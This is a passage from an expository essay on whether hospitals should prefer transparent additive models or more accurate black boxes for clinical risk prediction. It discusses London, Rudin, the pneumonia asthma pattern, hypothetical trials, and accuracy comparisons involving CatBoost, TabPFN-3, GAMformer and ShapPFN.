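Researchers could test directly whether seeing a model's curves helps reviewers find errors. They could take a model whose curves experts consider sound, plant several errors as dangerous as the asthma pattern, and give it to independent teams. Some teams would see the curves, and the others would see only the usual performance figures and a few dozen sample predictions. If the teams with the curves found most of the planted errors and the others found few, the case for inspection would no longer depend on a few well-known stories. The same experiment could test whether written rules for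 removing a term, or a second team working separately, would help reviewers agree more.

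## The argument for putting accuracy first

A hospital could put its effort into testing whether a model works instead of asking reviewers to read the model's curves. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this in 2019. He argued that doctors already depend on treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, and that medical theories are often wrong. He concluded that a good record in careful tests is a better reason to use a treatment or a model than an explanation of how it works.

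### Aspirin, lithium and failed theories

London begins with the expectation that experts should be able to explain their decisions. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the properties of their materials and can calculate the loads on it.

Doctors often can't explain why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they were still unsure why it helps. London cites Aristotle's observation that people with experience but no theory can get better results than people who know only the theory. For example, someone who knows that chicken is healthy will eat better than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

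Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors also had a plausible theory for giving women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, but the treatment harmed patients and used up scarce resources. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. More of them developed the disease and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although someone had a reason to expect each one to work.

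London adds that doctors' own judgement is a kind of black box. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment in ways that are hard to put into words and that an equally qualified colleague might not agree with. A model is at least easy to test and improve.

London concludes that a hospital needs a good reason to choose a less accurate model, because the choice harms the patients whose illness the model misses. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something to offset the risk. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) take up the phrase in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

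London's standard of accuracy for black-box models is much stricter than a high AUC. He argues that developers should test a model on several datasets and then in prospective trials against ordinary care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then use it only for the decision it was tested on.

### London's reading of the asthma pattern

London discusses the pneumonia model and finds no bias in it. The model was right about what happens to asthmatics under standard care, and the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. This agrees with Caruana's remark that the same model would suit an insurer. But somebody has to notice that the question is different, and in the pneumonia project the researchers noticed because of a readable rule.

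London also suggests that, with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would have learned how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics who do not get intensive care. This is true only if the records include some asthmatics who did not receive that care.

A stronger argument is that people are tempted to read causes into patterns they can understand. One model for predicting readmission associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk. A doctor who learns this still doesn't know what to do about it, because the negative result may mean only that someone had a reason to order the test. London fears that people who can follow a model's associations will use them for purposes nobody has tested. The same danger came up with Table 2 coefficients, and making the model transparent does not remove it.

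### What the critics of explanations object to

Later critics have mostly made narrower objections. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object to post hoc explanations of black boxes. The algorithm that produces such an explanation learns from the black box's predictions, not from what happened to patients, and the reasons it gives may not be the reasons behind the prediction. Users are left with what they call "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the model works. Babic and colleagues also warn that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that anyone who uses these explanations to investigate a mistake may look for its source in the wrong place.

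In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) think current explanation methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when used for individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation, on both the developers' own data and data from elsewhere, as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and they advise against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

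| Critic | What the criticism covers | Does it reach a transparent model? |
|---|---|---|
| London | any general rule that puts explanation ahead of accuracy | yes, if the model is less accurate or people mistake its patterns for causes |
| Babic and colleagues | post hoc explanations of black boxes | no, though they oppose giving up deep learning altogether |
| Ghassemi and colleagues | current explanation methods for one patient's prediction, and rules that require them | partly, when a doctor uses the model's terms to judge one prediction |

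Babic and colleagues say their main criticism is not aimed at interpretable models. They also accept that complex models do not perform much better than simple ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful, as in most tables of patient data. They worry about lost accuracy mainly with images and genetic sequences.

Ghassemi and colleagues' objection applies less strongly to additive models. The list of terms for one patient is exactly what the model calculated, so it can't misdescribe the model. But the doctor still has to decide quickly whether those terms make sense for this patient. Neither of the 2021 papers, however, gives a strong reason against reading all the curves before a hospital adopts the model, though London's argument does if the readable model predicts less well.

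### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin shares the low opinion of post hoc explanations but concludes instead that hospitals should use models that need no separate explanation. Rudin's central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to a black-box model would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

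When a readable model imitates a black box, where it differs from the black box matters more than how often. Suppose a black box predicts risk for 10,000 patients, 500 of whom have asthma, and has learned to treat asthma as protective. A readable imitation that ignores asthma could match the black box for the other 9,500 patients. It would be 95% faithful but would hide the pattern a doctor most needs to see.

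Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without being exact. Human experts' explanations often differ from how they actually reached their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They cite a study in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. This is a fair defence of explanations as an aid to using a model, but a much weaker defence of their use in safety inspections, where the reader is looking for the rare exceptions that an approximation tends to leave out.

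Rudin also rejects the assumption that transparent models must be less accurate. In Rudin's view, a readable model can even lead to higher accuracy, because an analyst who sees what went wrong can process the data better for the next version. The faulty heart rates in the pneumonia data are the kind of problem such an analyst would find.

Rudin and London disagree mainly about who bears the burden of proof. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, Rudin would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions until someone shows that no interpretable model is as accurate. London would ask supporters of a simpler model to show that patients gain enough from it to make up for any lost accuracy. London's charge of lethal prejudice does not apply when the two models are equally accurate.

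### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard question whether greater accuracy leads to better health for patients. A prediction helps only if somebody responds to it well. Doctors may ignore a good model, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion, which is more common when users find the system opaque. Doctors also differ in what they want a system for. In one study, some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others cared less about accuracy because they wanted the system only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

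A hypothetical example shows how much doctors' response to warnings can matter. Out of 100 patients who are about to deteriorate, a black box flags 90 and a transparent model flags 85. If doctors act on half of the black box's warnings and 60% of the transparent model's, 45 patients get help with the black box and 51 with the transparent model. If doctors still acted on half of the black box's warnings, the transparent model would help more patients whenever they acted on more than 53% of its warnings, despite being less accurate.

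Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard conclude that a preference for accurate black boxes may be a lethal prejudice too. They also argue that designers have reason to build interpretable systems even if clinicians' preference for them is irrational, because clinicians may not use black boxes.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 60% is an assumption. In experiments, more explanation has not reliably increased clinicians' trust, and greater trust would do harm if doctors followed wrong warnings as readily as right ones. The argument shows that a model with a higher AUC is not necessarily better for patients, but not that the transparent model is better. The obvious way to find out is to run trials with real outcomes, as London demands.

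### Testing and explaining together

*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) called research on explanations "our main tool against loss of control" and argued that clinical validation alone could not prevent that loss. In the journal version, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call this research "a useful tool" instead. They answer seven common criticisms but accept that explanations can be wrong, that users bring biases to them, and that there is no agreed way to measure their quality. They advise using a simple, transparent model where possible.

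Their main reply is that a model can be both tested and explained. Hospitals should test every model thoroughly by default, and can then consider separately whether a particular use also needs explanations. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of medical images may not need explanations, but a model that predicts complications might, if doctors are supposed to evaluate its reasons.

Cinà and colleagues also think the objection about individual patients applies mostly to images, where a highlighted area may look like a kidney to the doctor but represent something else in the model. In health records, each feature already has a clear meaning. If an explanation singles out a patient's blood sugar and body mass index, a doctor can consider whether that makes sense and report any problem, which may turn out to affect many patients.

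They would also use explanations before a trial begins. Trials are slow and expensive, and most drugs that enter them fail, so developers should discard clinically implausible models first. Drug developers similarly test a compound in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people. The pneumonia researchers had considered a clinical trial of their neural networks, and withdrawing the networks may have kept asthmatics in that trial from being sent home.

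London's history of failed theories is a warning against relying too heavily on this kind of screening. The surgeons who favoured radical mastectomy also thought their approach was plausible. A panel that rejects every surprising curve could discard a model that has captured a real pattern, and the doctors in Hegselmann and colleagues' study agreed little about which curves to keep. Screening is most useful where a mistake would be dangerous and the medical knowledge is secure. Elsewhere, a strange curve is a reason to check the records before deciding whether to reject it.

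### Decisions about who gets care

London's argument is about patients' health, but people may want to understand a decision for other reasons. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley accept that if medical outcomes were all that mattered, unexplained AI would be no different from other gaps in medical knowledge. But medicine also involves relations between people, and some decisions determine who receives scarce care. Someone treated differently because of a machine's output has reason to want grounds that a person can understand and evaluate. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) likewise argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explanations.

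Babic and colleagues agree about this kind of case, although they criticize explanations elsewhere. They imagine a system that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who is eligible for a limited number of dialysis machines. For that system, they would use an interpretable model from the start, with clear rules set in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. For a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate black box.

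Many clinical risk models fall between these two examples. A model that predicts readmission is a forecasting tool until a hospital gives the 50 places in its follow-up programme to the patients with the highest scores. Patients who are turned away can then reasonably ask why their scores were too low.

### Is a risk model like a drug?

The case for accuracy relies heavily on a comparison with drugs. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) opposes straightforward use of black boxes by physicians, but it describes how a defender might argue that a medical AI system's recommendations rest on something at least as reliable as the data from lithium's randomised trials, because the system learns from large data sets.

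A drug trial and a test of a risk model on past records measure different things. In a trial of lithium, chance decides who takes the drug. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in their outcomes measures the drug's effect. When a developer tests a risk model on past records, the model doesn't change any patient's care. The test measures how well the predictions match what happened under the care that doctors had already chosen. More records make that test more precise, but they don't make it an estimate of what treatment does.

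London avoids this mistake by calling for prospective trials of the models themselves. In such a trial, the treatment being tested is the use of the model. Researchers randomly choose which doctors see its predictions, as in the trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997. A risk estimate can change a patient's health only through what someone does after seeing it, so the trial tests the model together with the doctors' response.

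Babic and colleagues defend the comparison between medical AI and drugs on different grounds. Many physicians know little about the trial behind a drug they prescribe, but they know that regulators approved it and other experts examined it. Medical AI could earn trust in the same way. As of 2021, however, manufacturers had brought most AI devices to the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusted such a device as much as an approved drug would usually be assuming trial evidence that did not exist.

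Cinà and colleagues call the comparison with drugs misguided and prefer one with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because they need to know how the machines can fail. This comparison supports less than they suggest. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, observes that most clinicians could not explain how ultrasound or computed tomography works. Operators need to know how a machine can fail rather than how it works. For a clinical risk model, that would include knowing about patterns like the asthma one, and nobody has a list of such patterns for a black box.

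### What a successful trial would leave unsettled

Suppose a risk model passes the kind of trial London asks for, with 10,000 pneumonia patients in each group, including 1,000 with asthma. The model has learned to treat asthma as protective, so doctors who follow it send patients with asthma home, and 20% of them die instead of 5%. But the model also identifies other patients in danger, and closer monitoring reduces the death rate among patients without asthma from 10% to 7%.

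| Deaths among | Usual care | Care guided by the model | The same model with the asthma error repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with asthma | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 9,000 other patients | 900 | 630 | 630 |
| All 10,000 patients | 950 | 830 | 680 |

The model saves 120 lives overall, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A hospital whose only choice is whether to use it should use it. But 150 asthmatics die who would have lived under usual care, and a version that sent them to intensive care would have saved them as well.

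The trial data contain the evidence of this harm, but researchers will find it only if they count deaths among asthmatics separately. Checking all 46 features at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms on average, so researchers normally choose a few groups in advance. A transparent model's curves can help them choose those groups and see what to repair afterwards. With a black box, they may have only the overall result, and they can't tell from it that a better version of the model exists.

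Even so, a trial like this would change the argument considerably. Until it is run, the asthma pattern is a reason to keep the model away from patients. Once the trial has shown that the model does more good than harm, a reviewer who wants to reject it because of that pattern would have to explain why the pattern should outweigh 120 lives. Transparency would still help the hospital make the model safer, but the trial would be the main reason to trust it.

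### When patients or treatments change

Grote's chief objection to the comparison with drugs is that a trial of a model is a less reliable guide to its effect elsewhere than a trial of a drug. Researchers often expect a drug to have a similar effect outside its trial if the trial included the relevant kinds of patients. A model can fail at another hospital in the same city if that hospital labels its data differently or treats different people. Grote's example is a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. When it was used at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it could not grade. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, sets this objection against London's argument.

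Drug trials and clinical risk models differ only in degree here, as Grote acknowledges that philosophers also dispute how far drug trials generalise. But a pill contains the same substance wherever a patient takes it, whereas a risk model's inputs depend on local habits, such as which blood tests doctors order and whether a clerk enters a normal heart rate as 0.

Grote calls transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. Developers could train a black box on data so varied that it would probably work at a new hospital, although medical datasets are rarely large enough. Even with a transparent model, a doctor can read a curve correctly without realising that it depends on a local habit, because the model doesn't contain the information needed to recognise this.

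How much the curves help depends on what has changed. If a new drug halves the odds of death for a group of patients, a modeller can subtract 0.69 from the log-odds of everyone in the group who will receive it. This also works for a black box, because the correction applies to the final prediction.

The harder case is a change in care that nobody realized the model relied on. Suppose a hospital runs short of beds and stops sending asthmatics straight to intensive care. Reviewers who had seen the model's asthma term of −0.75 and traced it to intensive care would know at once that the model was no longer safe for these patients. Users of a black box would have no reason to connect the new bed policy with the model. The continued auditing that London proposes would probably reveal the problem, but only after enough asthmatics had died to show up in the figures.

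The hospital has to weigh these advantages against any accuracy it gives up. If a black box in the invented trial had reduced deaths to 600, and the best transparent model had reduced them only to 680, as the repaired version did, then 80 more patients would have died because the hospital chose transparency. Faster adaptation to a future change in bed policy would be a poor excuse for those deaths. London's charge of lethal prejudice would then be justified. The remaining question is how often such gaps occur with tables of patient data.

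## What transparency costs in accuracy

On tabular patient data, the gap between the best transparent model and the best black box is usually about 0.01 in AUC or less. Caruana and colleagues found that their additive models matched the best black boxes they tried on the pneumonia and readmission data. But a small gap in AUC can affect many people, and a new kind of neural network has raised the accuracy that transparent models have to match.

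### A gap of 0.007 among twelve million people

*Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (Habbous, Austin and colleagues, 2026) predicts which adults in Ontario, Canada, would die within a year. The data cover 12,080,801 people, of whom 121,951 (1.0%) died. The features include age, sex, illnesses recorded in hospital and use of health services. The researchers compared logistic regression with seven methods that combine many decision trees, and one of these, CatBoost, did best.

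| Measure on the test set | Logistic regression | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| PR-AUC | 0.256 | 0.280 |
| Average calibration error | 0.22 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |

Calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed death rates across 100 groups of people sorted by predicted risk. An error of 0.22 points is about a fifth of the average risk, so it is not negligible.

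Out of every thousand pairs of a person who died and a survivor, CatBoost ranks seven more correctly. To translate this into people, suppose that Ontario used the score to offer extra care and accepted false alarms for 5% of survivors, or about 598,000 people. If the scores of those who die and those who survive form two bell curves of equal width, then

share of deaths flagged = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 1.645)

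where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the point that leaves 5% of a bell curve above it. Logistic regression would flag 65.6% of the people who go on to die, and CatBoost 68.2%. Among 121,951 deaths, that is about 3,200 more people flagged in time, for the same number of false alarms. This is only the net difference. The two models could disagree about many more people, because each would flag some that the other misses.

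Habbous and colleagues designed the score to adjust for risk in research, so nobody lost care because of this gap. If a hospital used such a score to offer an effective treatment, a gap of 3,200 people would be a strong reason to choose CatBoost.

However, some transparent models are more accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of death rise in a straight line with age, but in the Ontario data they rise by about 0.05 per year between the early twenties and early forties and by about 0.13 per year between the early eighties and early nineties. An additive model can fit a curve to these rates, so part of CatBoost's advantage probably comes from fitting curves, which doesn't require a black box.

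Better data also improved accuracy. When Habbous and colleagues gave CatBoost the type of cancer and a measure of kidney disease based on blood tests instead of diagnostic codes, its PR-AUC rose from 0.280 to 0.290. This increase was almost half as large as CatBoost's gain over logistic regression.

### When features interact

An additive model loses the most accuracy when the effect of one feature depends strongly on another. Mueller and colleagues tested an extreme case, an artificial outcome that occurs when exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature predicts the outcome by itself, so an EBM without pair terms had an AUC of 0.47, no better than guessing. Adding pair terms raised the AUC to 0.97. Pair terms could fail in the same way on a pattern that depends on three features at once.

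Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared additive models on six ordinary datasets, two of which show how much the accuracy lost to transparency can vary. One is a survey of 70,692 people, half of them with diabetes. The other records bicycle rentals, where the effect of the time of day differs between working days and weekends.

| Model | Diabetes (AUC, higher is better) | Bicycle rentals (typical error, lower is better) |
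|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.825 | 141.9 |
| EBM, single-feature curves only | 0.829 | 99.8 |
| EBM with pair terms | 0.831 | 49.4 |
| BAM | 0.824 | 66.0 |

Adding pair terms, which model interactions between two features, halves the error in predicting bicycle rentals but raises the AUC for predicting diabetes by only 0.002. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia and readmission models also gained less than 0.004 in AUC from pair terms. Clinical tables seem to contain few interactions strong enough to improve accuracy much, at least among the features hospitals record.

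BAM, Koike's own method, is meant to make the model easier to read. With five pair terms per feature, as in Koike's comparison, an EBM for the diabetes data can have 126 graphs, many with irregular contours. BAM has only 15 terms, each a single smooth hill or hollow over two features, described by its height, centre, widths and tilt. A doctor could look through 15 of these maps in a few minutes. But on the diabetes data BAM predicted no better than logistic regression, which is even easier to read. A hill with one peak also can't show a sudden drop at a treatment threshold, so BAM is a poor choice for finding the kind of pattern Lengerich and colleagues look for.

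### Prediction without training on the hospital's data

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models. Their developers train a neural network once, on a very large number of tables, and users then apply it to new tables without training it again. TabPFN, a leading example, learned entirely from artificial data. Its training repeats three steps:

1. A program invents a random process in which some features influence others and the outcome, and generates a table from it.
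2. The program hides the outcomes of some rows, and the network predicts them from the remaining rows.
3. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors, then invents another table.

After millions of tables, the weights stay fixed. A hospital enters its past patients with their outcomes, adds a row for a new patient, and receives a probability. This is called in-context learning, because the network adapts to the examples in its input without any change to its weights. In mathematical terms, the network approximates

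p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where x is the new patient, y the outcome, D the hospital's table and φ one possible process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the table better.

In-context learning makes the patterns harder to inspect than in earlier black boxes. An EBM trained on a hospital's records contains an age curve that anyone can read. TabPFN uses the same weights for a table of pneumonia patients as for a table of bank loans, so those weights hold nothing specific to the hospital. A relationship such as the one between asthma and survival arises only while the network processes the table. An analyst can still use SHAP or vary one feature at a time, but these methods are post hoc, meaning they explain the model's predictions after it has made them.

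The first TabPFN handled tables of about 1,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes a version that handles a million rows with up to 200 features. On TabArena, a standard benchmark, one pass through this network outperforms every other model, including combinations of models tuned for the task. On tables of up to a million rows, it also beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

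Prior Labs counts over 200 published applications of the TabPFN family and lists clinical risk prediction among the main uses of tabular data. The count covers many fields and measures how widely researchers have adopted the models, not whether patients have benefited.

TabPFN-3 adds a separate input signal for each missing value, so users don't have to fill gaps in medical records with an average. This avoids the false drop in risk that mean imputation produced in the intensive-care data. But users can't see how the network responds to that signal, whereas in an EBM they could look up the score for a missing value.

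### TabPFN-3 on hospital records

Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, tested eight tabular foundation models and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on eight clinical datasets. The table shows their AUCs for five of the datasets and the average across all eight. TabFM, with about 1.6 billion weights, is a much larger foundation model than TabPFN-3.

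| Dataset | Rows | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.885 | 0.901 | 0.909 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.828 | 0.842 | 0.844 |
| SUPPORT2 (seriously ill hospital patients) | 9,105 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.984 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care, one hospital) | 26,538 | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
| eICU (intensive care, many hospitals) | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.771 |
| Average of all eight datasets | | 0.911 | 0.908 | 0.914 |

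The foundation models did better on the two small datasets, and XGBoost did better on the two large intensive-care datasets, where it beat TabPFN-3 by about 0.03. But the comparison on the large datasets was uneven, because XGBoost trained on about 18,000 rows of MIMIC-III while TabPFN-3 received at most 3,000. Cannistraci and Vogt also ran TabPFN-3 only once per prediction, although it normally averages several runs.

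They checked how much their restrictions mattered by comparing their results with the public TabArena leaderboard. On datasets with more than 3,000 rows, their foundation models scored between 0.007 and 0.029 below the published figures. The limit on rows could therefore explain most of TabPFN-3's deficit on the intensive-care data. The results reasonably indicate what to expect at a hospital whose computers can handle only a few thousand patients at a time, but not at one that can run TabPFN-3 on its whole database.

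Cannistraci and Vogt mainly wanted to find out how much of these networks is necessary, so they replaced most of each network's layers with one linear formula. Cutting TabFM from 24 layers to one lowered its AUC on eICU only from 0.771 to 0.757. But with the alarm threshold unchanged, the share of dying patients who were flagged fell by 17 percentage points, because the shortened model predicted lower risks for many of them. A lower threshold could catch some of these patients again, but a hospital that compared only the AUCs would not know it needed one.

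The study did not include an additive model, so it does not directly measure how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model. The closest comparison comes from cardiovascular screening, where a transparent additive model came within 0.001 of TabICL, another foundation model. Repeating that comparison on intensive-care records, with TabPFN-3 using every available row, would be useful.

### How GAMformer produces its curves

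Mueller and colleagues trained a network called GAMformer to produce the curves of an additive model. It combines in-context learning with a model people can read.

1. The program divides each feature's values into 64 bins, with about the same number of patients in each.
2. It turns each patient's bin for each feature into a list of numbers, and adds a code for the patient's outcome.
3. Twelve layers of the network update these lists through attention, an operation that mixes information from related lists. The layers alternate between attention across features, which relates one patient's measurements to each other, and attention across patients, which relates different patients' values of the same feature.
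4. For each feature, the program averages the lists of the patients who died and, separately, those of the patients who survived.
5. A small decoder network turns each average into 64 numbers, one height per bin. The difference between the heights for death and for survival gives one curve for the feature.
6. To predict a new patient's risk, the program finds the patient's bin for each feature, looks up the heights, adds them and converts the total to a probability.

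Nobody can follow steps 3 to 5, in which the network produces the curves. This hardly matters for a safety check, because the prediction in step 6 depends only on the curves, which people can read and edit as they can an EBM's.

Mueller and colleagues trained GAMformer on more than 100 million artificial tables, then tested it on 30 public datasets of up to 2,000 rows, including some on diabetes, breast cancer and liver disease. The original TabPFN had the best average rank, ahead of both readable models, GAMformer and the EBM. With terms for pairs of variables, the readable models performed about as well as XGBoost, which uses boosted trees. Without those terms, GAMformer ranked slightly ahead of the EBM.

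GAMformer's main limitation is that it stops improving once a real table has more than about 1,000 rows, twice the 500 in each artificial table it learned from. On four larger datasets, two of them from intensive care, the EBM overtook it as the number of patients grew. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the number of features in the artificial tables, 100 in one place and 1 to 10 in another. If the second figure is right, even the pneumonia data, with 46 features, has far more than any table GAMformer learned from.

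Very small datasets can also be a problem. In a test with a simple linear outcome, GAMformer had an AUC of 0.49 with 32 cases and 64 features, against 0.63 for the EBM. With 512 cases and the same number of features, its AUC was 0.95, against 0.89 for the EBM. Mueller and colleagues write that GAMformer consistently matched or outperformed the EBM in this test, but the 32-case result contradicts that.

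GAMformer takes 0.17 seconds and the EBM takes 0.65, but the half-second difference doesn't matter to a hospital that trains a model once a year. The EBM is the better choice for a hospital with tens of thousands of records. GAMformer might suit a clinic whose data covers a few hundred patients and a modest number of features.

### Could a smoother curve hide a treatment threshold?

Mueller and colleagues tested GAMformer on 30 random samples of 10,000 patients from MIMIC-II, an intensive-care dataset, and produced risk curves for each sample. The curves made broad medical sense. Risk rose with age, was high at both very low and very high heart rates, and was higher for less conscious patients.

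In tests with artificial data, however, GAMformer's curves were noticeably smoother than the EBM's. Mueller and colleagues suggest that training may have biased the network toward smooth curves. This bias could hide the jumps and reversals that treatment thresholds cause in a risk curve.

The best evidence against this concern is that GAMformer reproduced the sharp drop that mean imputation causes in the MIMIC-II lung measurements. But this drop was unusually easy to find, because most patients had the imputed value. A treatment threshold might affect only a few patients in a hundred and change their risk by less than imputation did here.

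GAMformer's 64 bins also limit what its curves can show. With 10,000 patients, each bin holds about 156, whereas an EBM's 1,024 bins could hold about ten each. Suppose doctors start a treatment when a blood marker reaches 5, and the death rate falls there from 24% to 16%. If one bin runs from 4.6 to 5.4, with equal numbers of patients on either side of 5, it can have only one height, equivalent to a risk of about 20%. The graph would then show two smaller drops, at 4.6 and 5.4, and none at 5, so someone searching for drops at round numbers would miss the change.

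Binning affects extreme values more, because the highest bin contains everyone in the top 1.6%. Chronic dialysis patients are so rare in intensive care that nearly all of them could fall in that bin if most had very high creatinine. The model might then not show a fall in risk among the highest values.

A smoother model can still be a useful check on a tree-based one, since trees sometimes produce spurious jumps, as Chang and colleagues found with blood pressure. A jump that appears in both an EBM and GAMformer is less likely to be an artifact of the trees. However, a smooth GAMformer curve is weak evidence that no threshold exists. Researchers could measure how weak by adding jumps of known size to artificial outcomes and counting how many GAMformer shows.

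The published heart-rate graphs for GAMformer and the EBM use different vertical scales. GAMformer's runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 and the EBM's from about −0.5 to 1.5, so curves that look equally steep rise or fall by very different amounts.

### Predictions from similar patients

A foundation model can also show which past patients a prediction came from. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes:

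predicted risk = Σ wᵢyᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past patient i had the outcome and 0 if not, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The network places every patient at a point in an abstract space, and past patients closer to the new patient get larger weights. If three similar patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second died, the predicted risk of death is 30%.

On 55 public datasets, this version classified 82.87% of cases correctly, compared with 83.33% for ordinary TabICL, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the weights were usually spread over too many cases for anyone to read. In a table of 10,000 patients, the typical spread would be equivalent to weighting about 2,900 of them equally. Using only the five nearest patients makes the list short enough for a doctor to read, but reduces accuracy to 81.28%, about two percentage points below ordinary TabICL.

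The method's choice of similar patients seems medically sensible in at least one example. Miftachov and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary search for the five nearest neighbours, using 154 people from a diabetes dataset. It classified 116 people correctly, ten more than the ordinary search. The neighbours it chose were much closer to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, the main risk factors, but less close in skin thickness and insulin.

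With this method, a clinician gets similar cases but no general pattern. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, the list might contain five earlier asthmatics who all survived, which would look reassuring. A doctor who opened their full records might notice that all five had gone straight to intensive care, even if treatment was not a feature in the model. A curve can't provide that detail. But the doctor would have to think of checking the records for every patient, whereas a reviewer needs to notice a suspicious asthma curve only once.

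The word "similar" can also be misleading, because the network uses past patients' outcomes to place people in the space. It may place two patients close together because it associates them with the same risk, even though their illnesses have little in common.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the last step of TabPFN-3 is now also a weighted average of past outcomes. Its developers chose this design so that the network could handle many categories, not to explain predictions, but researchers could examine whether the weights help doctors.

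### Shapley values built into the prediction

*Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) introduces ShapPFN, a network that produces a baseline and one contribution per feature, then adds them up to make its prediction. During training, a penalty pushes the contributions towards Shapley values, which SHAP estimates afterwards for other models.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy. ShapPFN's average AUC was 0.848, the same as that of a small version of TabPFN with the same basic design but no built-in explanations. The full TabPFN v2 reached 0.872, but it is a different and more extensively trained network, so the 0.024 gap is not due to the explanations. Nobody has yet shown that a network as strong as TabPFN v2 could include them without losing accuracy.

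ShapPFN's explanations agreed closely with those from a standard SHAP program (R² = 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) and took 0.06 seconds on average instead of about ten minutes. Sena and Azevedo compared the two only on datasets with few features, because the standard program is so slow. They also trained ShapPFN on artificial tables with two to five features and at most 200 rows, far smaller than a hospital database.

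ShapPFN and a GAM both add up a contribution from each feature, but blood pressure's contribution in a GAM depends only on blood pressure, while in ShapPFN it can depend on everything else about the patient. Two people with the same blood pressure can therefore receive different contributions, so a clinician gets only a set of scores for one patient. If asthma had a score of −0.2 for an asthmatic with pneumonia, an alert doctor would be suspicious, but could not tell from the score whether the model treats all asthmatics that way, and could not delete the pattern with a single edit.

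### Images, readings over time and doctors' notes

All these comparisons use tabular data. For an X-ray, a curve for each pixel would be useless, so a hospital that wanted to use an additive model would first need people or another network to turn the image into measurements, such as the size of a shadow on the lung. The model would miss anything those measurements leave out.

Readings over time present a similar problem. Suppose one patient's heart rate falls steadily from 120 to 80 over two days and another's rises steadily from 80 to 120. Both have the same average and variability, so an additive model that receives only those two summaries gives them the same score, although the second patient may be deteriorating. Adding a column for the trend solves this problem, but somebody has to think of it, and each new summary gives doctors another graph to interpret.

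*Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when a model that reads doctors' notes is made more transparent. The study divided intensive-care admission notes into eight sections, such as the main complaint and the medical history. A language model scored each section separately, and the average of the scores determined the predicted risk of death. With the largest language model tested, this additive version had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.874 for a version that read the whole note at once. If both versions gave false alarms for 5% of survivors, the additive one would miss an estimated 32 more of the 1,020 deaths in the test set, assuming the risk scores follow bell curves.

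The loss probably arises because one section can change the meaning of another. A laboratory result may be normal for most people but worrying for someone of the age given in another section. Adding terms for pairs of sections recovered part of the loss in PR-AUC, and training the additive version to imitate the ordinary one recovered more. On a second set of notes, from patients leaving hospital after intensive care, the two approaches performed about equally well.

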